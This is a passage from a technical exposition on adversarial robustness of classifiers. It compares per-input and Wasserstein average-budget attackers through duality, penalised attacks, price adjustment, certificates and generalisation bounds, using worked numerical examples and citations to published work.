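$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{\gamma_i\ge0}\bigl\{\gamma_i\,\varepsilon^p+\phi_{\gamma_i}(\theta;x_i,y_i)\bigr\}.$$

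For a locally linear loss at order 2, this formula is exact. At an input with gradient norm $g$, a perturbation of squared size $k$ can raise the loss by at most $g\sqrt{k}$, so at radius $\varepsilon$ the loss rises at a rate of $\gamma_i=g/(2\varepsilon)$ per unit of extra budget. For the four inputs with gradient norms 1, 1, 1 and 9, and $\varepsilon=1$, the multipliers are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5. A small amount of extra budget therefore raises the loss nine times as much at the fourth input as at any of the others, but a per-input attacker cannot move budget between inputs.

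An average-budget attacker transfers budget between inputs until extra budget would raise the loss at the same rate at every input. That rate is the shared price $\gamma$, here 2.29. Each input then moves by $g/(2\gamma)$, which is 0.22 for the flat inputs and 1.96 for the steep one. These match the moves given by the first-order formula. Finding them under a budget required a quantity computed from the whole data set, but once the price is known, the attacker can compute each input's move without looking at the others.

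When gain curves are not concave, using a separate multiplier for each input overestimates the per-input attacker's error rate. The multipliers give the error rate of an attacker who may split each input and must keep only the mean cost at that input within $\varepsilon^p$. The true per-input attacker gains nothing from splitting, because every part of the mass must stay within $\varepsilon$. With the ten inputs and $\varepsilon=2$, the attacker who can split inputs flips all of the four nearest and a share $4/r^2$ of each of the others, for an error rate of 60.2%. The true per-input attacker reaches 40%, and the attacker with one pooled budget reaches 73.1%.

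Penalising the longest move, $W_\infty$, does not recover the per-input attacker either. Zhang and colleagues study this penalty. Once one input moves by $t$, all the others can move by $t$ without increasing the penalty, so the problem no longer separates across inputs. In addition, $V_\infty(\varepsilon)$ need not be concave in $\varepsilon$. For the ten inputs, it rises by 0.1 at every multiple of 0.5. If the penalty per unit of distance is below 0.2, the attacker chooses a radius of 5 and flips all ten inputs. If it is above 0.2, the attacker does nothing, so no penalty singles out the radius 2.

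Even with a shared price, the best moves of different inputs are related. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out that an optimal penalised attack with squared Euclidean cost cannot be improved by swapping the destinations of two inputs with the same label. The swap would leave the total loss unchanged, so if it lowered the total cost, the attack would not have been optimal. Exact solutions found input by input have this property, but approximate ones may not. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which gradient ascent, run on each input separately, takes two inputs to different local maxima, and swapping their destinations would reduce the total cost. They prove that an attack falls short of the optimum by at least $\gamma$ times the largest cost reduction that reassigning destinations could achieve.

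### How strong the penalised attacker is

For a given model and price, let $T(x,y)$ be the point to which the penalised attacker moves $x$. The realised budget is the mean cost of these moves, and the attacked loss is the mean loss after them:

$$\hat\rho=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(T(x,y),x)^2\bigr],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta;T(x,y),y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\hat\rho .$$

This assumes squared distances and that a best point exists for each input. How does such an attacker compare with one who has a per-input budget? If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, the answer is

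$$V_\infty\bigl(\sqrt{\hat\rho}\,\bigr)\;\le\;A\;\le\;V_\infty\bigl(\sqrt{M/\gamma}\,\bigr).$$

Any attack within an average budget of $\hat\rho$ causes a loss of at most $\gamma\hat\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$, by the argument for the upper bounds above, and this equals $A$. The penalised attack is therefore an optimal average-budget attack for the budget it uses, as Sinha and colleagues also note, so $A=V_2(\sqrt{\hat\rho})$. The lower bound follows because an average-budget attacker is at least as strong as a per-input attacker with the same radius.

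The upper bound holds because the penalty limits how far the attacker moves any input. Leaving an input in place incurs no penalty, so the attacker moves it by $d$ only if $\gamma d^2$ is at most the resulting increase in loss. That increase is at most $M$, so $d\le\sqrt{M/\gamma}$. A per-input attacker with this radius could make all the same moves, and may find ones that increase the loss more because it incurs no penalty. At order $p$, the corresponding radius is $(M/\gamma)^{1/p}$. Sinha and colleagues use the same limit of $M/\gamma$ on a move's transport cost to bound how much the realised budget can differ between a sample and the full distribution.

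In the ten-input example with $\gamma=1/16$, if the penalised attacker leaves the tied input alone, it causes an error rate of 0.7 and the realised budget is 3.5. A per-input attacker whose radius is the square root of that budget, 1.87, causes an error rate of 0.3. At the upper radius of 4, a per-input attacker causes an error rate of 0.8, which is 0.1 higher than the penalised attacker's because the per-input attacker also succeeds on the tied input.

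Under the zero-one loss, the upper bound is exact apart from ties, because the penalised attacker flips exactly the inputs whose nearest error is within $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$. The lower bound can be far too low. If the nearest error is just within this distance for 1% of inputs and beyond it for the rest, the realised radius is a tenth of the upper one, and a per-input attacker limited to the realised radius causes no errors. With a linear loss of equal slope at every input, the lower bound is exact because all inputs move by the same amount.

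Cross-entropy has no finite $M$, so the upper bound doesn't apply to it directly, but a limit on the loss's slope can be used instead. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a move of length $d$ raises the loss by at most $Ld$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma d^2$, so no input moves farther than $L/\gamma$.

### A fixed price is not a fixed budget

The realised budget depends on the model, and training changes the model. Near an input with gradient norm $g$, the penalised attacker at order 2 maximises $gt-\gamma t^2$ over the distance $t$. The best distance is $g/(2\gamma)$, and so the realised radius is

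$$\sqrt{\hat\rho}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}}{2\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=5$ and a root-mean-square gradient norm of 2, the radius is 0.2. If training halves all the gradients, the radius falls to 0.1. The model has become less sensitive, but the attacker has also become weaker, and the attacked loss combines the two effects. The increase in loss that the attack causes falls from 0.4 to 0.1. It would have fallen only to 0.2 against an attacker whose average budget stayed at a radius of 0.2.

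The drift depends on the order of the average. At order $p>1$, the best distance is $(g/p\gamma)^{1/(p-1)}$, so halving the gradients reduces the realised radius by 75% at order 1.5, by half at order 2 and by 21% at order 4. At order 1, if the loss has a constant slope, the attacker stays put when the slope is below $\gamma$ and moves as far as it can when the slope is above $\gamma$. The order-1 result for linear classifiers with cross-entropy follows from this. On an unbounded input space, the surrogate is infinite at any price below the steepest slope $\|\beta\|_*$. At $\gamma=\|\beta\|_*$ it equals the ordinary loss, because no move raises the loss by more than the penalty. Higher prices only increase the term $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the minimum is $V(0)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$.

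Linear regression with squared loss shows that a fixed price can also make the attacker too strong. Write $b=\|\beta\|_*$ and let $S$ be the root mean square residual. At order 2, the surrogate of an example with residual $r$ is the maximum of $(|r|+tb)^2-\gamma t^2$. When $\gamma>b^2$, averaging it over the examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]=\frac{\gamma S^2}{\gamma-b^2},\qquad \sqrt{\hat\rho}=\frac{bS}{\gamma-b^2}.$$

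Setting the realised radius to $\varepsilon$ gives the price $\gamma=b^2+bS/\varepsilon$, and substituting this into the duality formula gives the exact value $(S+\varepsilon b)^2$ found earlier. When the residuals are 1 and 3 and $b=\varepsilon=1$, the price is 3.24. At this same price, a model with the same residuals but half the $b$ has a realised radius of 0.37 instead of 1. If $b$ instead rises above 1.8, $b^2$ exceeds the price and the surrogate becomes infinite.

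Sinha and colleagues trained networks on MNIST by several methods and attacked all of them at the same prices. The realised budgets differed by orders of magnitude, and at nearly every price the network trained with the penalised attack had the smallest. They read a small realised budget as a sign of stability, which is reasonable because it means the loss changes little near the data. But because the realised budget depends on the network, the attacked losses of two networks at the same price are not results against equally strong attackers. Sinha and colleagues allowed for this when they chose training settings for the competing methods. They trained their own network at a price of about 0.37, measured its realised budget, and used the square root of that budget as the radius for the others.

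A value of the price $\gamma$ is also hard to carry over from one paper to another, because $\gamma$ is measured in units of loss per unit of cost. If one implementation scales pixels from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, the same attack at order 2 requires values of $\gamma$ that differ by a factor of $255^2 = 65{,}025$.

### The surrogate is not the loss under attack

The mean surrogate is lower than the attacked loss by $\gamma\hat\rho$, the penalty on the attacker's perturbations. In the ten-input example, the surrogate is 0.48, but the attack causes errors on 70% of the inputs. Reporting the surrogate as the model's loss under attack would understate that loss by almost a third.

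Training on penalised attacks minimises the surrogate. Each update computes the gradient at the attacked inputs, just as in ordinary adversarial training, which makes it easy to assume that the attacked loss is the objective. The two can rank models differently. Suppose that the loss is linear around each input. Model A has an ordinary loss of 0.50 and a root-mean-square gradient norm of 2, whereas model B has an ordinary loss of 0.68 and a gradient norm of 1. At order 2 and $\gamma=5$, their losses are:

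| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean surrogate at $\gamma=5$ | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Attacked loss at $\gamma=5$ | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Realised radius at $\gamma=5$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worst-case loss $V_2(0.2)$ | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Training at this price would choose A. B looks much better on attacked loss, partly because its attacker has half the radius of A's. With an average budget of radius 0.2 for both, B is better by 0.02.

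Model A therefore has the lowest surrogate at $\gamma=5$ without being the best model for the budget it realises there. But a model $\theta^*$ with the lowest worst-case loss for some budget does minimise the mean surrogate at some price. Let $\gamma^*$ be the price that makes the duality formula exact for $\theta^*$. At $\gamma^*$, the formula's right-hand side is an upper bound on every other model's worst-case loss, which is at least that of $\theta^*$. So no other model has a lower mean surrogate at $\gamma^*$. For model B and a radius of 0.2, that price is 2.5, where the surrogate is 0.90 for A and 0.78 for B. Someone who trains at many prices and solves each problem exactly will therefore find a best model for every budget among the minimisers, but must compare the candidates at a common budget to identify it.

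### Adjusting the price to hold a budget

Staib and Jegelka chose to work with the budget directly, partly because no closed formula gives the price for a desired radius. A numerical search is easy in principle, however, because the realised budget never rises when the price does. Suppose that the attacker picks an attack with loss $a$ and cost $k$ at price $\gamma$, and one with loss $a'$ and cost $k'$ at a higher price $\gamma'$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

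$$a-\gamma k\ge a'-\gamma k',\qquad a'-\gamma' k'\ge a-\gamma' k .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\gamma'-\gamma)(k-k')\ge0$, so $k\ge k'$. For a fixed model, one can therefore search for the price by bisection, starting from one price that is too low and one that is too high.

During training the model keeps changing, so the price has to follow it. The quantity to minimise, $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$, is convex in $\gamma$, and its slope is $\rho-\hat\rho$ wherever the slope exists. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ is then

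$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,(\rho-\hat\rho),$$

with the price kept at zero or above. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, use this rule. For each batch of images they compute the attack, adjust the price according to the batch's mean cost, and then update the network. If the attack spends less than the budget, the price falls and the next attack moves farther.

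In the locally linear example, the target budget is $\rho=0.04$. When the gradients halve, the realised budget falls to 0.01, and one update with a step size of 20 lowers the price from 5 to 4.4. If the gradients then stay the same, further updates bring the price towards 2.5, where the realised radius is again 0.2.

The rule also works when there are ties. In the ten-input example, the price would stay near 1/16 while the realised budget alternated between 3.5 and 5.1. The total change in the price is $\eta$ times the sum of the differences $\hat\rho-\rho$. If the price stays bounded, so does this sum, and the average realised budget therefore approaches 4. Over many steps, the attacker would flip the eighth input about 5/16 of the time. On a real network the result is less exact, because each batch gives a noisy estimate of the realised budget and the attack is approximate.

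Bui and colleagues criticise training at a fixed price because, like PGD, it uses only local information about each image. This criticism seems too strong. For any given model, an exact attack at a fixed price distributes perturbation among images in the same way as the best attack with an average budget equal to the amount the fixed-price attack used. PGD with a fixed radius does not do this. However, fixing the price gives no control over the size of that budget.

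### Costs with a cap

A cap on each move, as considered earlier, makes the cost infinite beyond some distance $h$. The duality formula becomes

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Bigl\{\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{d(x',x)\le h}\bigl\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\,d(x',x)^p\bigr\}\Bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where the cap still applies when the price is zero. The theorem of Blanchet and Murthy assumes finite costs, so Bui and colleagues proved a separate version for capped ones. The result of Zhang and colleagues allows infinite costs from the start, which also covers the rule against changing labels.

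The price shows whether the cap or the budget limits the attacker. In the ten-input example at order 2, a cap of 3 left part of the budget unused, so extra budget would not help the attacker and the price is 0. With a cap of 4, the attacker uses the whole budget and the price is again 1/16.

If the cap $h$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the average budget adds no further restriction. The best price is then zero, and the formula reduces to the mean of the highest loss within $h$ of each input. When $h=\varepsilon$, this is $V_\infty(\varepsilon)$, the objective of ordinary adversarial training. Bui and colleagues prove this equivalence with an average budget of order 1, for PGD-based training and for two variants with different losses, TRADES and MART.

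Capping each perturbation at radius $h$ also keeps the surrogate finite for squared loss when the order $p$ is below 2, because the largest loss within that radius is finite. For the penalised attacker, the upper radius in the two-sided bound becomes the smaller of $h$ and $(M/\gamma)^{1/p}$. As $\gamma$ falls to zero, the attack becomes an ordinary per-input attack of radius $h$.

The infinite cost is hard to use with gradient methods, so in practice Bui and colleagues replace it with a finite one. Within the radius $\varepsilon$, the cost equals the distance, and each additional unit of distance beyond it costs $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a small positive number. With $\tau=0.1$, for example, moving an image by $1.5\varepsilon$ costs $6\varepsilon$. The attacker can stay within the average budget of $\varepsilon$ by leaving five other images untouched, whereas a per-input attacker can never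 move an image beyond $\varepsilon$. With a hard cap equal to the budget, their method would have the same objective as ordinary adversarial training, so any advantage of the average budget over the per-input one has to come from the moves beyond $\varepsilon$ that the finite cost permits.

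## What a guarantee under one budget says about the other

A certificate against an average-budget attacker also covers a per-input attacker with the same radius, who is never stronger. Adding the upper bound from duality gives a chain that Sinha and colleagues use to certify a network on a set of test examples. For every radius $\varepsilon$ and every price $\gamma\ge0$,

$$V_\infty(\varepsilon)\;\le\;V_p(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)\bigr].$$

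Computing the right-hand side takes one maximisation per example, and the result bounds the loss that either attacker can cause. Sinha and colleagues write the chain of inequalities in units of transport cost, with both attackers limited to $\rho=\varepsilon^p$.

The ten-input example shows how much each step gives away. The last column keeps the price at 1/16, the best price for $\varepsilon=2$.

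| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Per-input error rate | Average budget, $p=2$ | Bound at $\gamma=1/16$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 25.6% | 49.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 44.0% | 54.4% |
| 2 | 40% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 97.5% | 104.4% |

The per-input and average-budget values are equal only when the attacker gains nothing by moving budget between inputs, as with a linear loss that has the same slope everywhere. The bound on the right is exact when $\varepsilon^p$ equals the budget the attacker actually uses at that penalty, so computing the surrogate at several penalties and keeping the lowest bound for each radius can give a tighter bound.

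All this assumes that the surrogate is the true inner maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed surrogate is too small, and the certificate can be lower than the loss a better attack would cause. With squared Euclidean distances and a loss whose gradient changes gradually, a large enough penalty makes the inner problem strongly concave, which means that the objective curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It then has only one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it. If the curvature is at least $\lambda$ everywhere and the gradient has length $g$ where ascent stops, the computed value is within $g^2/(2\lambda)$ of the maximum. At the penalty that Sinha and colleagues used on MNIST, the problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The computed surrogates may be too low for the other 2%.

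The chain also bounds only averages. A mean worst-case loss of at most 0.2 over 10,000 images allows a loss of 2,000 on one of them, so the bound gives almost no information about whether a particular image is safe.

### From cross-entropy to errors

When a classifier errs, some wrong class has at least as high a probability as the correct one. The correct class then has probability at most 1/2, so, as Le and colleagues point out, the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. The zero-one loss is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$. If the worst-case cross-entropy under either budget is at most $B$, the robust error under that budget is at most $B/\log 2$. A bound of 0.2 limits the error rate to 28.9%, while a bound of $\log 2$ or more doesn't limit it at all.

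The conversion is often loose. For the earlier linear classifier with a margin of 5 at every input, at order 2 and $\varepsilon=1$, the worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.057, which limits the error rate to 8.2%. The true worst-case error rate is 4%, because each error requires a move of length 5. The attacker who maximises cross-entropy moves a few inputs by about 10, far past the boundary, and the extra loss on those inputs raises the bound without adding errors.

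### From certified radii to an average budget

Some verification methods give each input a certified radius $a_i$, a distance within which they prove that the classifier makes no error. (For an input that the classifier already gets wrong, $a_i=0$.) The true distance $r_i$ to the nearest error is then at least $a_i$. If the attacker can afford to flip shares $s_i$ of the inputs,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,a_i^p\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,r_i^p\;\le\;\varepsilon^p .$$

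Every choice of shares that is within the budget therefore stays within it when $a_i$ replaces $r_i$ in the knapsack problem. The maximum of the new problem is an upper bound on the error rate under an average budget, and the same list of radii can be used for every order and every budget. If the radii are replaced with the distances at which attacks find errors, the maximum is a lower bound.

If every certified radius is half the true distance, the bound at radius $\varepsilon$ equals the true error rate at $2\varepsilon$. In the ten-input example at order 2, the bound is 73.1% at $\varepsilon=1$, where the true value is 44%.

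A certificate at a single radius is much less informative. If a method proves only that all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs have no error within $\varepsilon_0$, the knapsack gives a bound no better than the earlier one from Markov's inequality, $\alpha+(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0)^p$, which is useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\varepsilon_0$ because it is then at least 1.

The surrogates themselves supply certified radii. By definition, $\phi_\gamma$ is at least the loss at any point minus the cost of getting there, and an error has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$. Hence, for any input whose surrogate is below $\log 2$,

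$$r_i^p\;\ge\;\frac{\log 2-\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)}{\gamma}.$$

So the terms of the chain give guarantees about single inputs, which averaging discards. With $\gamma=1$, order 2 and a surrogate of 0.2 at an input, the model makes no error within a distance of 0.70 of that input. For a new image with no known label, the same calculation with the predicted label gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change.

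Using these radii in the knapsack never gives a weaker bound than dividing the mean bound by $\log 2$. An input with a surrogate above $\log 2$ counts as one error in the knapsack, but may count as several in the division. In the example with margins of 5, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.05 gives every input a certified radius of 3.7, and the knapsack bound is 7.3% instead of 8.2%.

### From an average budget to a larger per-input radius

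In the opposite direction, the chain gives less than an average-budget certificate can deliver. Suppose that an attacker with an average budget of radius $\varepsilon$ can cause errors on at most a share $\alpha$ of the mass. Then a per-input attacker can cause errors on at most the same share at every radius

$$t<\varepsilon\,\alpha^{-1/p}.$$

Suppose instead that more than $\alpha$ of the mass lay within $t$ of an error. Moving a share $s$ of that mass to errors would use at most $s\,t^p$ of the average budget $\varepsilon^p$. Since $\alpha t^p<\varepsilon^p$, the attacker could move a share slightly larger than $\alpha$ without exceeding the budget, which contradicts the guarantee.

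If $\alpha=10\%$, the per-input radius is almost $3.2\varepsilon$ at order 2 and almost $10\varepsilon$ at order 1. An average-budget certificate is hard to obtain, but one with a low error rate also gives a guarantee against a per-input attacker at a radius well above its nominal one.

For losses other than the zero-one loss, *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) uses per-input attacks to bound the rise in loss under an average budget from above and below. Each input has a gain curve, which gives the rise from its unattacked loss at each cost $k$. The upper bound is the concave envelope of the pointwise maximum of these curves, evaluated at $\varepsilon^p$. The loss need not be convex, differentiable or continuous.

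The upper bound is pessimistic for varied data because it uses the highest curve. In the ten-input example, the input at distance 0.5 alone determines the bound. At order 2, the bound reaches 100% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the true error rate is 25.6%. Chu's lower bound at $\varepsilon=2$ is 60.2%, the figure found earlier for an attacker who can split inputs but not transfer budget between them.

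### Ranking models by cross-entropy

The model with the lower loss under attack does not necessarily make fewer errors, although people often compare models by this loss. Le and colleagues prove that ranking by loss and ranking by errors agree for every data set, every radius and every pair of classifiers only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss, plus a constant that may depend on the label. The constant does not affect the rankings because the attacker cannot change labels. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the loss based on score gaps that many attacks use do not have this form.

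Mean cross-entropy and accuracy can rank two models differently even without an attacker. Suppose there are two classes and one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the inputs and 0.4 on the rest, while another gives it 0.6 everywhere. The first model has the lower mean cross-entropy, 0.10 compared with 0.51, but it misclassifies a tenth of the inputs and the second misclassifies none. Le and colleagues extend such examples to worst-case losses by placing the data points far apart, each in a large region of constant scores, so that an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ changes almost nothing.

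Their second theorem shows that, at any positive radius, there are a data set and two models such that one model has no robust errors, while the other has a lower worst-case cross-entropy but a robust error arbitrarily close to 100%.

Suppose all the data lie at one point and the order is 2. Model C gives the correct label a probability of almost 1 everywhere except at a single point $1.026\varepsilon$ away, where the probability is 1/2, which counts as an error. The attacker can move 95% of the mass there within the budget, so C's worst-case error is 95% and its worst-case cross-entropy is about $0.95\times0.693=0.658$. Model D gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 everywhere, so it makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.673.

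The same problem arises under per-input budgets. If 95% of the data lies at a distance of $\varepsilon$ from C's weak point and the other 5% at $2\varepsilon$, a per-input attacker produces the same numbers. Both theorems hold at every order from 1 to $\infty$.

These are existence results about arbitrary scoring functions, and a function with a one-point flaw does not closely resemble a trained network. The factor of $\log 2$ also rules out such an extreme reversal among models with low worst-case losses, because a model with a robust error of 95% must have a worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.658. If the better-ranked model's worst-case cross-entropy is 0.07, its robust error is at most about 10%.

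Milder reversals do occur in practice. Le and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other published networks, using the same candidate attacks for both losses. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at orders 1, 2 and $\infty$. They also found individual test images for which a network that misclassified the image had a lower cross-entropy than another that classified it correctly. This can easily happen with ten classes, because a correct answer can have a cross-entropy of up to $\log 10\approx2.3$. They chose the images for this property, so the examples don't show how common it is. The losses measured under attack are also only lower bounds on the worst-case losses.

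### Unseen data

Everything so far concerns the examples on which someone computes the bound. To cover the distribution $P$ that produced them, Sinha and colleagues add an error term. If the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every model in the class satisfies

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\,\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+e_n(t)$$

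at every radius. Part of $e_n(t)$ is proportional to $M\sqrt{t/n}$ and is small for large data sets. The rest depends on covering numbers, which count how many models one needs so that every model in the class has nearly the same loss as one of them at every input. The count grows with the richness of the class.

For a smoothly parametrised class, this part grows like the square root of the ratio of the number of parameters to $n$. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, the square root is about 4, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constants. A certificate of that size is uninformative for a loss that ranges between 0 and 1.

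Sinha and colleagues accept that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the error term out of their plots. On synthetic data, when the budget is near the one realised in training, the plotted curve is only slightly above the worst-case loss on test data. This is evidence that robustness carried over from training to test examples in that experiment, but without the error term the curve is not a certificate for unseen data.

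They suggest applying the chain directly to test examples. That certifies only the test set itself, but a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) extends it to the whole distribution at little cost. Suppose that someone fixes the model and the price before looking at the test set, and that the loss lies between 0 and $M$. The surrogate then also lies between 0 and $M$, so with probability $1-\delta$ its mean over the distribution exceeds its test mean by at most

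$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For error rates measured on 10,000 test images, the margin for sampling error at 99% confidence is 1.5 percentage points. Trying 20 penalty values and keeping the best raises it to 1.9. The margin doesn't involve covering numbers unless the model was chosen on the same data, because the certificate otherwise applies to a single fixed model. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it must first be capped or replaced by the error bound from certified radii.

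### When the ball has to contain the true distribution

Staib and Jegelka use a different argument, which needs no assumption about the class of models. If the training sample is within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the true distribution, and an attacker moves the true distribution by at most $\varepsilon_2$, then by the triangle inequality the attacked distribution is within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of the sample. A model that withstands an average budget of $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ on the training sample therefore withstands an attacker with budget $\varepsilon_2$ on unseen data, whether that budget applies per input or on average.

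The difficulty is the size of $\varepsilon_1$. In $D$ dimensions, the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from typically shrinks only like $n^{-1/D}$ once $D$ is more than twice the order of the distance, so halving it takes $2^D$ times as much data.

A volume argument shows how severe this is. Suppose 784-pixel images were spread evenly over all brightness values between 0 and 1. A max-norm ball of radius $t$ has a volume of at most $(2t)^{784}$, so 60,000 such balls cover at most half of the space when $t=0.49$. Half of the probability would then lie farther than 0.49 from every training image, and $\varepsilon_1$ would be at least 0.35 at order 2, whereas Staib and Jegelka trained on MNIST with a total radius of 0.1. Real digits occupy a far smaller region, and the rate depends on that region's dimension. But even with 10 effective dimensions, halving the distance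 takes 1,024 times as much data.

Chu's generalisation bound needs a budget of the same slow order, but it does not depend on the number of parameters. Chu suggests that it could be useful for some networks with far more parameters than examples.

At order $\infty$ the argument usually fails, even when inputs are bounded. Suppose the data fall into two equally likely tight clusters a distance of 1 apart, and a sample of 100 has 53 points in one and 47 in the other. Turning the sample into the true distribution means moving 3% of the mass across the gap. This makes $W_1$ about 0.03 and $W_2$ about 0.17, but $W_\infty$ is at least 1. With more data the imbalance shrinks, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ shrink with it, but $W_\infty$ stays at 1 or more unless the split is exact.

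The rule against changing labels creates the same problem for Wasserstein distances of every order, because it puts the classes infinitely far apart. If 10.2% of the training images are sevens and the true share is 10%, no Wasserstein ball of finite radius around the sample contains the true distribution. The triangle argument therefore has to be amended, for example by making the distance between classes finite or, when the true class shares are known, by comparing the distributions within each class.

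### Guarantees without the slow rate

A guarantee can hold even when the true distribution is outside the ball, provided that the worst-case loss around the sample exceeds the quantity to be bounded for the models under consideration. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2023) uses this to show that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ can suffice in any dimension, up to smaller error terms. The data distribution must satisfy a transport inequality, which excludes heavy tails and, in its stronger forms, data in separate clusters. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) uses similar conditions and covers both per-input and average budgets, for losses that are Lipschitz or piecewise smooth.

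Le and Malick (2025), in *Universal Generalization Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, no longer need the transport inequality or an error term. They show that, with high probability, the worst-case loss around the sample is at least the true expected loss. They assume bounded data and a suitably compact class of continuous losses, which can include those of ReLU networks. The budget must be large enough for the sample size, but not so large that the attacker can push all the data to where the loss is highest.

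A radius that shrinks with $n$ suits protection against sampling error, but an actual attacker's radius stays the same however much data the defender collects. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) covers this fixed-radius case. It compares the lowest worst-case loss that any model in a class can achieve on the sample with the lowest on the true distribution. For losses between 0 and $\beta$, the probability that one exceeds the other by $2D_n+\eta$ or more is at most $\exp(-2\eta^2n/\beta^2)$, where $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class. A model that nearly solves the training problem is also nearly optimal against the attacker on the true distribution.

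Their bound does not depend on the radius. They point out that one earlier bound for a fixed radius grows without limit as the radius shrinks when the order is above 1, and that others leave an error that does not vanish as the sample grows.

The theorem covers hard per-input limits, and also transport costs that are zero up to some distance and rise beyond it, like the softened caps used in adversarial training. The losses must share a Lipschitz constant in the input, and the cost of every permitted move must be below some common limit. An average budget adds slightly to the complexity, because the proof has to control the surrogate at all values of the Lagrange multiplier at once. For a cost that grows like the $q$-th power of distance, this is like adding about $q$ parameters to the model. A per-input limit has no multiplier, so it adds nothing. By this theorem, the choice between the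 two budgets hardly affects how much data a guarantee needs.

The complexity of the model class affects $D_n$. Suppose that covering the class to accuracy $\eta$ takes about $(1/\eta)^m$ models, where $m$ is the number of parameters, and that the loss cannot exceed 1. Ignoring the small term for the Lagrange multiplier, $D_n$ is about $10.6\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 43 for a million parameters and 60,000 examples. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 45,000 examples per parameter. For large networks, a certificate computed on fresh test data is more realistic.

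Birrell and Shen also allow an attacker to reweight the examples before moving them, within a limit set by an $f$-divergence. Reweighting can bring the sample's class proportions in line with the true ones, so the attacker can sometimes reach the true distribution even when labels stay fixed. The guarantee for this attacker applies only to classification. It also requires every move within a class to have a finite transport cost, which excludes the hard per-input limit. Each class adds a probability that the guarantee fails, and this is small for every class only if the sample contains enough examples of the rarest class.

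## Training with average budgets and testing with per-input attacks

A model trained against an average-budget attacker has faced the stronger opponent, so one might expect it to resist per-input attacks better than a model trained on those attacks. If training is exact and both attackers have the same radius, it can do no better. Write $V_p(\varepsilon;\theta)$ for the worst-case loss of model $\theta$, $\theta_p$ for the model that minimises it, and $\theta_\infty$ for the model that minimises $V_\infty(\varepsilon;\theta)$. Then

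$$V_\infty(\varepsilon;\theta_\infty)\;\le\;V_\infty(\varepsilon;\theta_p)\;\le\;V_p(\varepsilon;\theta_p)\;\le\;V_p(\varepsilon;\theta_\infty).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each model minimises the loss under the attack it was trained against, and the middle one is the earlier result for a fixed model. Average-budget training therefore limits the loss under per-input attack, but per-input training achieves a loss at least as low. The difference between the first two terms is the extra loss under per-input attack from training with an average budget. It is at most the difference between the first and last terms, which is the average-budget attacker's advantage on $\theta_\infty$.

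The two kinds of training can lead to very different models. Suppose there are ten inputs and $\varepsilon=2$. With classifier E, every input is 2.1 from its nearest error. With classifier F, two inputs are 1.9 from their nearest errors and the other eight are 5 away.

| Classifier | Per-input, radius 2 | Average budget, $p=2$, radius 2 | Per-input, radius 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0% | 90.7% | 100% |
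| F | 20% | 33.1% | 20% |

Training on the error rate under per-input attack would select E, which places every input slightly farther from the decision boundary than the attack can move it. Average-budget training would select F, which sacrifices robustness on two inputs so that the rest take large perturbations to flip. The last column shows that F also has a lower error rate than E under per-input attack if the test radius is larger than the training radius.

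The chain holds for exact attacks and exact training, and it compares losses on the training set at one radius. Experiments use approximate attacks, count errors on unseen images and usually test at several radii. When average-budget training does better in a per-input test, one of these differences must explain the result.

### Stored radii on MNIST

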